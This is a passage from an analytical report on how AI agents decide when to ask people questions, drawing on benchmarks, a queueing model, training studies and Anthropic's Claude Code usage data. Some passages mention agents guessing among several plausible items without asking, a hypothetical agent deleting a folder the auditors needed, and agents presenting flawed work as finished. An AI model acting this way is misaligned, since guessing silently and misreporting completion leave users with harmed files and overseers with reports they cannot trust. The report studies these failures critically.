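| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
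| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a job, while information about inputs remains useful until about halfway. This roughly holds for MCP-Atlas, where jobs take only 6 to 20 actions and one wrong choice at the start can waste most of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through a job still raised the pass rate from 0.46 to 0.71. But some of those jobs had an expected length of one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes timing seem to matter less than it does.

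They also write that a clarification after the midpoint can be worse than none. The main evidence is from MCP-Atlas, where clarifying inputs at 90% of the way through a task gave a pass rate of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for no clarification. That is a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of model and task. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information never did worse than none, so harm from late answers is possible but not well established.

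Their explanation for the effect of timing is more useful than any fixed percentage. Let $V(t)$ be the value of an answer that arrives at time $t$, and $C(t)$ the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. Then

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

because the agent can't take those actions back. If the storage agent doesn't know whether the manager wants folders deleted or archived, every deletion makes the answer less valuable. A question about the ownerless folder keeps its full value until the agent deletes that folder, even if it is the last one in the job.

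This design measures the value of an answer and leaves out the agent's judgement, because the agent doesn't have to notice the gap, decide to ask or word the question. If $q(t)$ is the probability that an agent first asks the right question at time $t$, its expected gain from asking, before subtracting the cost of its questions, is

$$\text{gain} = \sum_t q(t)\,V(t)$$

Forced injection estimates $V(t)$ by delivering the answer at a chosen time, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would have asked. An agent that never asks has $q(t) = 0$ throughout and gains nothing, however valuable the answer would have been. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation has a similar limitation when the evaluator offers help that the agent didn't request.

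In another 300 sessions, three of the models were allowed to ask for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of them asks at the best time. However, they ran these sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal made little difference at any point, so we can't tell from them how much asking at a better time would have helped. Sonnet also succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking later and less often.

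### Several agents and one person

In the tests so far, each agent has its own user, who always has time to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model in which several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in the records. In each period, it can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing piece. It can also submit a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds first.

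Consider an agent that has finished all its other work and submitted its question while the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if

$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the search succeeds, $\eta$ the cost of the person's time to answer, $w$ the cost of each period of delay, $a$ the chance that the person is available in any period and $c$ the cost of searching. The average wait is $1/a$ periods, so the left side is the expected saving from a search. If $\eta$ and $w$ are both 1, the person is available half the time and a search costs 0.1, the agent should keep searching as long as its chance of success is above 1 in 30.

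An agent that still has other work may do better to ask sooner. If the storage agent asks about one folder while others remain, it can process the others while it waits, whereas a search would take time away from them. If only one folder is left, waiting achieves nothing, so the agent should try a promising search first. In one of Wang and colleagues' numerical examples, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the agent follows the best possible policy in both cases. Counting human contacts would make the agent look less independent only because it had more to do.

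Their main result is that no priority score calculated separately for each agent can always identify which question the person should answer first. Their example has three agents and a person who is always available.

| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Submitting and answering each question carries a penalty of 0.1. If only A and B are waiting, the person can answer one while the other agent searches. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B will need an answer in the next period, at a penalty of 1.1, so the expected penalty is 0.99. If the person answers B first, there is a 25% chance that A will need one, at a penalty of 4.1, so the expected penalty is about 1.03. The person should therefore answer A first.

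Once there is also C, whose agent can't find its answer in the records, the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. If the person answers A first, B will probably still need help, so B and C have to queue, and the average cost after the first period is 2.04. If the person answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C, and the average is 1.75.

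So even an agent with a perfect estimate of its own uncertainty can't tell from its own task whether its question should take priority. Horvitz's rule avoids this problem because it deals with one program and one user. Wang and colleagues propose a central controller that estimates how much each pair of agents would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the controller's costs averaged 0.07% above the minimum and were 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules for asking.

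In another experiment, gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks under the controller. It chose the right supplier all 640 times, but the controller decided when to ask, so the experiment didn't test whether gpt-6.1-sol could judge that for itself. The mathematical model also assumes that agents never act on a guess, so it can't represent an agent that deletes the ownerless folder without asking.

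### Training the decision to ask

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a model can be trained to ask. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, on Qwen3 32B, a model with openly available weights. The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received up to one more point for the share of blockers it had found, but nothing for finishing the task correctly.

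They trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rates all improved. The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps, although 30 tasks give only a rough measure of the effect.

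The reward also sets a value on the user's time. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That threshold may suit a developer sitting at the screen, but it would make an agent ask a busy manager too often.

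In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to decide when an agent should ask. They saved simulated tasks at 1,036 points and continued from each one in every way the task allowed: asking the user, searching, taking a reversible action or taking an irreversible one. They then trained a small model on the 3,115 recorded outcomes to choose between these options, leaving the agent unchanged.

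The second model raised the agent's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575. It worked best when it stopped intervening once it had made the same choice three times in a row. The gains are modest and come from small Qwen3 models, but they show that developers can improve the decision to ask without changing the agent's other abilities.

The experiments answer the report's three questions as follows.

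| Experiment | Who starts the contact? | Is asking the agent's own ability? | What does asking well do to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | The agent | Yes | Can raise the pass rate and the gain per question |
| Trinh and colleagues, HiL-Bench | The agent | Yes | Raises Ask-F1, and is necessary to pass |
| Gulati and colleagues, forced injection | The experimenters | Not tested | Nothing |
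| Wang and colleagues | A central controller | No | Lowers the total cost |
| Liu and colleagues, *Agents' Last Doubt* | A second model | No, a separate model decides | Can raise the overall score |

### Results for models of autumn 2026

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.00. Opus 4.6 has 38.33 on this leaderboard, about half the top score. It has 24 in the paper, so the leaderboard scores aren't comparable with the paper's.

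The same models ask much less in some other settings. *EgoUseBench* (2026) and *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) both test agents that operate a computer for a user. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users often left out requirements when they asked for information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Not every case needed a question, and the tasks differ considerably from those in HiL-Bench. Still, Scale Labs instructs agents in HiL-Bench to use ask_human when they can't resolve something themselves, so the scores partly reflect how well a model asks when told to.

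*EgoUseBench*, from November, shows why success rates are a poor substitute for measuring whether agents ask when they should. Its clarification tasks require the agent to pick the item the user means on a website. In 20 of 23 successful runs, the model Terra chose while at least two items were still plausible. Gemini did so in 18 of 21. A benchmark that checked only the final choice would have given these correct guesses full marks.

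### Simulated users and planted gaps

The simulated user in HiL-Bench is much easier to work with than a manager because it answers immediately and correctly and never loses patience. It is less helpful than a person when one question covers two blockers, because it answers only one of them, although grouping questions would save a real user time. It also rejects some good questions; in a check against human judgements, it recognised 91% of the relevant ones.

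Users may also not know the answer. In one case from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. A real user might have noticed the problem and changed the request, or might have been just as confused. In that benchmark's information tasks, when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

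Planted gaps also have a single correct answer, written in advance. This makes scoring reliable but leaves out many reasons to consult a person. The manager may not have decided whether to keep the ownerless folder, or may need permission from someone else. None of these tests covers a case where the agent asks a good question and the person doesn't know the answer and asks what the agent thinks.

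Gaps are also far more common in these tests than in most jobs. Suppose an agent asks about 80% of real gaps and about 5% of the decisions that have none. In a test with 40 decisions and four gaps, it asks about five questions on average, and 64% of them are necessary. In a storage job with 1,000 folders and one gap, it asks about 51, and fewer than 2% are necessary. The agent's judgement is the same in both cases, but the storage manager would probably stop reading its questions before reaching the one about the ownerless folder.

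## What deployed agents and their users do

In the experiments, researchers knew where the gaps were because they had put them there, but nobody has a list of the gaps in real work. Usage records can still show when an agent asked something, when its user stopped it and how long it worked in between. Anthropic published a study of such records, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026.

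### Two kinds of record

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, through which other companies connect their software to Claude. The API traffic comes from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls, each with the conversation that led up to it. Claude Code is the better source on questions and interruptions because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish, but nearly all the work in it is software engineering.

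For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the conversations. Claude classified them instead by how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and why work stopped. Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way is therefore probably too high.

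### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic measured the length of turns, which last from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came from a small number of unusually long turns.

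The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic infers that, besides better models, the causes included users becoming more trusting and ambitious and the product improving. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. By mid-February the number of users had doubled, which may have changed the mix of work.

Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but staff may also have learned to write instructions that needed less correction.

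### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The product's default settings contribute to the pattern by requiring manual approval until the user changes them.

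These figures compare people at different stages, so they don't necessarily show individuals changing their habits. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by publication, a user had to start about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input however the user supervises the agent.

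The API data show a similar pattern. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Why Claude stops and why people stop it

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

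Anthropic also finds that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that the gap widens as tasks become more complex. Anthropic shows this in a chart and gives no rates in the text. Its figure of "more than twice" compares complex tasks with simple ones, not Claude Code with its users.

Anthropic had Claude identify common reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

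| Why Claude stops itself | Share | Why people interrupt Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or details that help to diagnose a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had got stuck or was doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
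| To ask for a password or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have the user approve an action first | 11% | They now wanted something different | 5% |

Claude's reasons for stopping don't include finishing the task, so the percentages on the left seem to cover only stops before the end. Offering a choice and clarifying a request account for 48% of these stops. Both ask for the user's preferences, which is typical of level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Requests for access or approval, another 23%, are more typical of level 4. An approval gate could replace only the 11% in the last row, because a rule that blocks an action can't offer the user a choice between two designs.

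The reasons for interrupting are more mixed. When a user supplies missing context, Claude may have failed to ask for something it needed, or it may have had no way to know that anything was missing. At least 14% of interruptions came from people who had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, so a high interruption rate isn't necessarily a sign of poor work.

### A question ends the turn

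A turn ends when the agent asks a question or finishes the job, so asking shortens the measured period of autonomous work. If the storage agent has an hour's work and asks about the ownerless folder after 40 minutes, it has one turn of 40 minutes and another of 20. An agent that deletes the folder without asking has a single turn of 60 minutes.

The effect is largest among the longest turns, which Anthropic uses as its main evidence of growing autonomy. If an agent asks questions at random moments, on average once every $m$ minutes, the probability that it works for $t$ minutes without asking is

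$$P(\text{no question}) = e^{-t/m}$$

If an agent asks a question every 30 minutes on average, 22% of sufficiently long jobs reach 45 minutes without one, compared with 47% if it asks every 60 minutes. Halving the rate of questions would more than double the number of turns that reach 45 minutes, even if the agent's ability to do the work hadn't changed. Training an agent to ask more often, as Anthropic says it trains Claude to do on ambiguous tasks, would make such turns less common. The rise from 25 to 45 minutes would be easier to interpret alongside the rate of questions in the same months.

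Anthropic's remarks about asking are more favourable than its measure, turn length, which captures only the autonomy Claude loses by asking. Anthropic describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy when it stops to consult someone, but adds in a footnote that asking is "itself a form of agency", since Claude chooses to seek guidance when it could have continued. Feng and colleagues' distinction between agency and autonomy makes these remarks compatible.

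Anthropic also argues that autonomy depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. If a user explains in advance which records the company must keep, the agent has less to ask, and a product with a planning stage can move questions to the start of the job. In either case, the same model then works longer without stopping. Comparing two models by their longest turns could therefore credit one of them for its users' careful instructions.

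### Whether the pauses came at the right moments

The data can't show whether Claude paused when it should have. Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks as a sign that it is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the result.

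Complex tasks also usually take more steps, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more often during them. If it had a 1% chance of asking at each step, it would ask in about 10% of turns with 10 possible steps and 22% of turns with 25, more than twice as often. Counting questions per step, instead of per turn or session, would help rule out this explanation.

HiL-Bench can calculate precision and recall because its designers know every blocker. In real sessions, researchers could roughly estimate precision by checking whether the user's answer changed what the agent did next. If users often reply that either option is fine, the agent is probably asking too many questions. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the times the agent guessed and nobody noticed. Later corrections would reveal some of those guesses, but a manager might not discover for months that the agent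 had deleted a folder the auditors needed.

### What the AI Agent Index records

Usage data from one company can't show how other products involve their users. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues compared 30 products as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information for each. They used public documentation, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and didn't test how the agents behaved.

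They assigned each product a range on Feng and colleagues' five levels.

| Type of product | Number | Typical levels | The user's part during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | Usually replies after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Has few opportunities to step in |
| Enterprise agents, during design | 13 | 1–2 | Sets the triggers, actions and limits |
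| Enterprise agents, once deployed | The same 13 | 3–5 | May have no part, because an event such as a new email starts the agent |

Some products don't fit the typical range for their category. Staufer and colleagues class both Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent as chat products. They place Claude Code at levels 1 to 4, depending on its settings, and ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4.

The index has five fields on autonomy and control: the autonomy level, which actions need approval, how users can monitor the agent's work, how they can stop it, and usage statistics. No field covers the agent's own questions. These come up only under the autonomy level, where the description of level 4 mentions contact when the agent meets a blocker, and the entry for Claude Code adds that the agent will ask for clarification as needed. The index's short description of level 3 mentions an agent that takes the initiative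 over long periods but leaves out the timely consultation that Feng and colleagues consider essential at that level.

As a result, the index can report that 20 of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent, and that four have no documented way to do so despite working autonomously. Four browser agents require approval only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The index has no comparable figure for how many agents ask when an instruction is unclear. A separate field could record what the agent asks about, how the question reaches the user and whether a deployer can turn questions off. Documentation alone wouldn't establish whether the questions were good. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

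### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or to the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

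This measure can distinguish sessions of equal length in which the user decided very different things, but it doesn't identify who raised a decision. If Claude offers two designs and the user picks one, the choice presumably counts as the user's, just as it would if the user had specified the design at the start.

The report also counts how many actions Claude takes after each message from the user. The average is about 10, and around 2% of sessions average more than 100. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per message, and when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Asking the user a question lowers this count, much as it shortens a turn. An agent that takes 60 actions after one instruction averages 60 per message, but if it stops halfway to ask something, it averages 30.

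Claude took about five actions per message for users who were novices in the subject and 12 for experts. The difference persisted within each kind of work, which supports Anthropic's earlier point that autonomy depends partly on the user. Experts' instructions may leave less to ask about. However, the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions and who corrected whom, so the rating depends partly on how the session went.

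The study excludes sessions that run without a person, such as those inside automated software pipelines. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. The study's figures therefore describe how people divide work with an agent when they are present, but not what an agent does when nobody is there to answer.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of the same kind of data, using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Researchers at Stanford University found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, while Claude assisted, and that friction was often productive, because people who saw where Claude had misunderstood them then clarified what they wanted. This suggests that an extra exchange is not always a drawback. The researchers saw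 only totals that Claude had compiled, and Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories that nobody can check against the conversations.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. It defines a turn as a series of interactions "bounded by human input" and focuses on the longest turns. An answer to the agent's question is human input, so it ends the turn, as it does under Anthropic's definition.

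### Completing research tasks without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's internal use of agents, measures how often agents succeed at tasks rather than how often they interact with people. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work and were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

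An agent that asked a researcher a necessary question and then finished the task correctly presumably wouldn't count as having completed it on its own. Yet the researcher could find that far more useful than a wrong result presented with confidence. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often need close supervision because work that appears finished can contain serious mistakes. Separately counting the tasks agents complete after one or two questions would show how much of the remaining work needs only a little help.

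### Task length is a different measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours on such a task, since it may be much faster than a person.

METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models are weaker where success depends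 on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Anthropic's February study contrasted the length of turns in Claude Code with METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while METR's estimate was nearly five hours. METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human, and Anthropic's measures elapsed time in use, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of a model's autonomy that people use. METR's tests also involve no human interaction, whereas in Claude Code the agent asks questions and users interrupt.

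A time horizon therefore can't show whether an agent knows when to consult someone. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon. An agent that recognised those failures and stopped would have the same horizon as one that submitted wrong answers. The agent that stopped would be much safer to leave alone with the company's files.

The table applies the report's three questions to these measures.

| Measure | Who starts the contact? | Is asking the agent's own ability? | What does asking well do to the result? |
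|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, length of turn | Not distinguished | Not distinguished | Shortens the turn |
| Anthropic, reasons for stopping | The agent or the user, counted separately | Yes | Nothing, because quality isn't scored |
| Staufer and colleagues, control fields | The software for approval, the user for stopping | No separate field | Nothing |
| Anthropic, actions per message | Not distinguished | Not distinguished | Lowers the average |
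| OpenAI, tasks completed alone | Not stated | Not counted | May exclude the task from the successes |
| METR, time horizon | Nobody | Not tested | Nothing |

The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of task that agents can manage in real research. Naam writes that the length of task agents could manage inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. METR's own findings lend this some support. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

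Missing information may explain another part of the difference. A benchmark task usually includes the information the agent needs, whereas in a company only a colleague may know some of it. If so, agents that asked colleagues for it could finish more of the longer tasks even if their technical skill did not improve. OpenAI could test this by giving agents the same research tasks with and without a colleague to consult, and recording the results and how many questions the agents asked.
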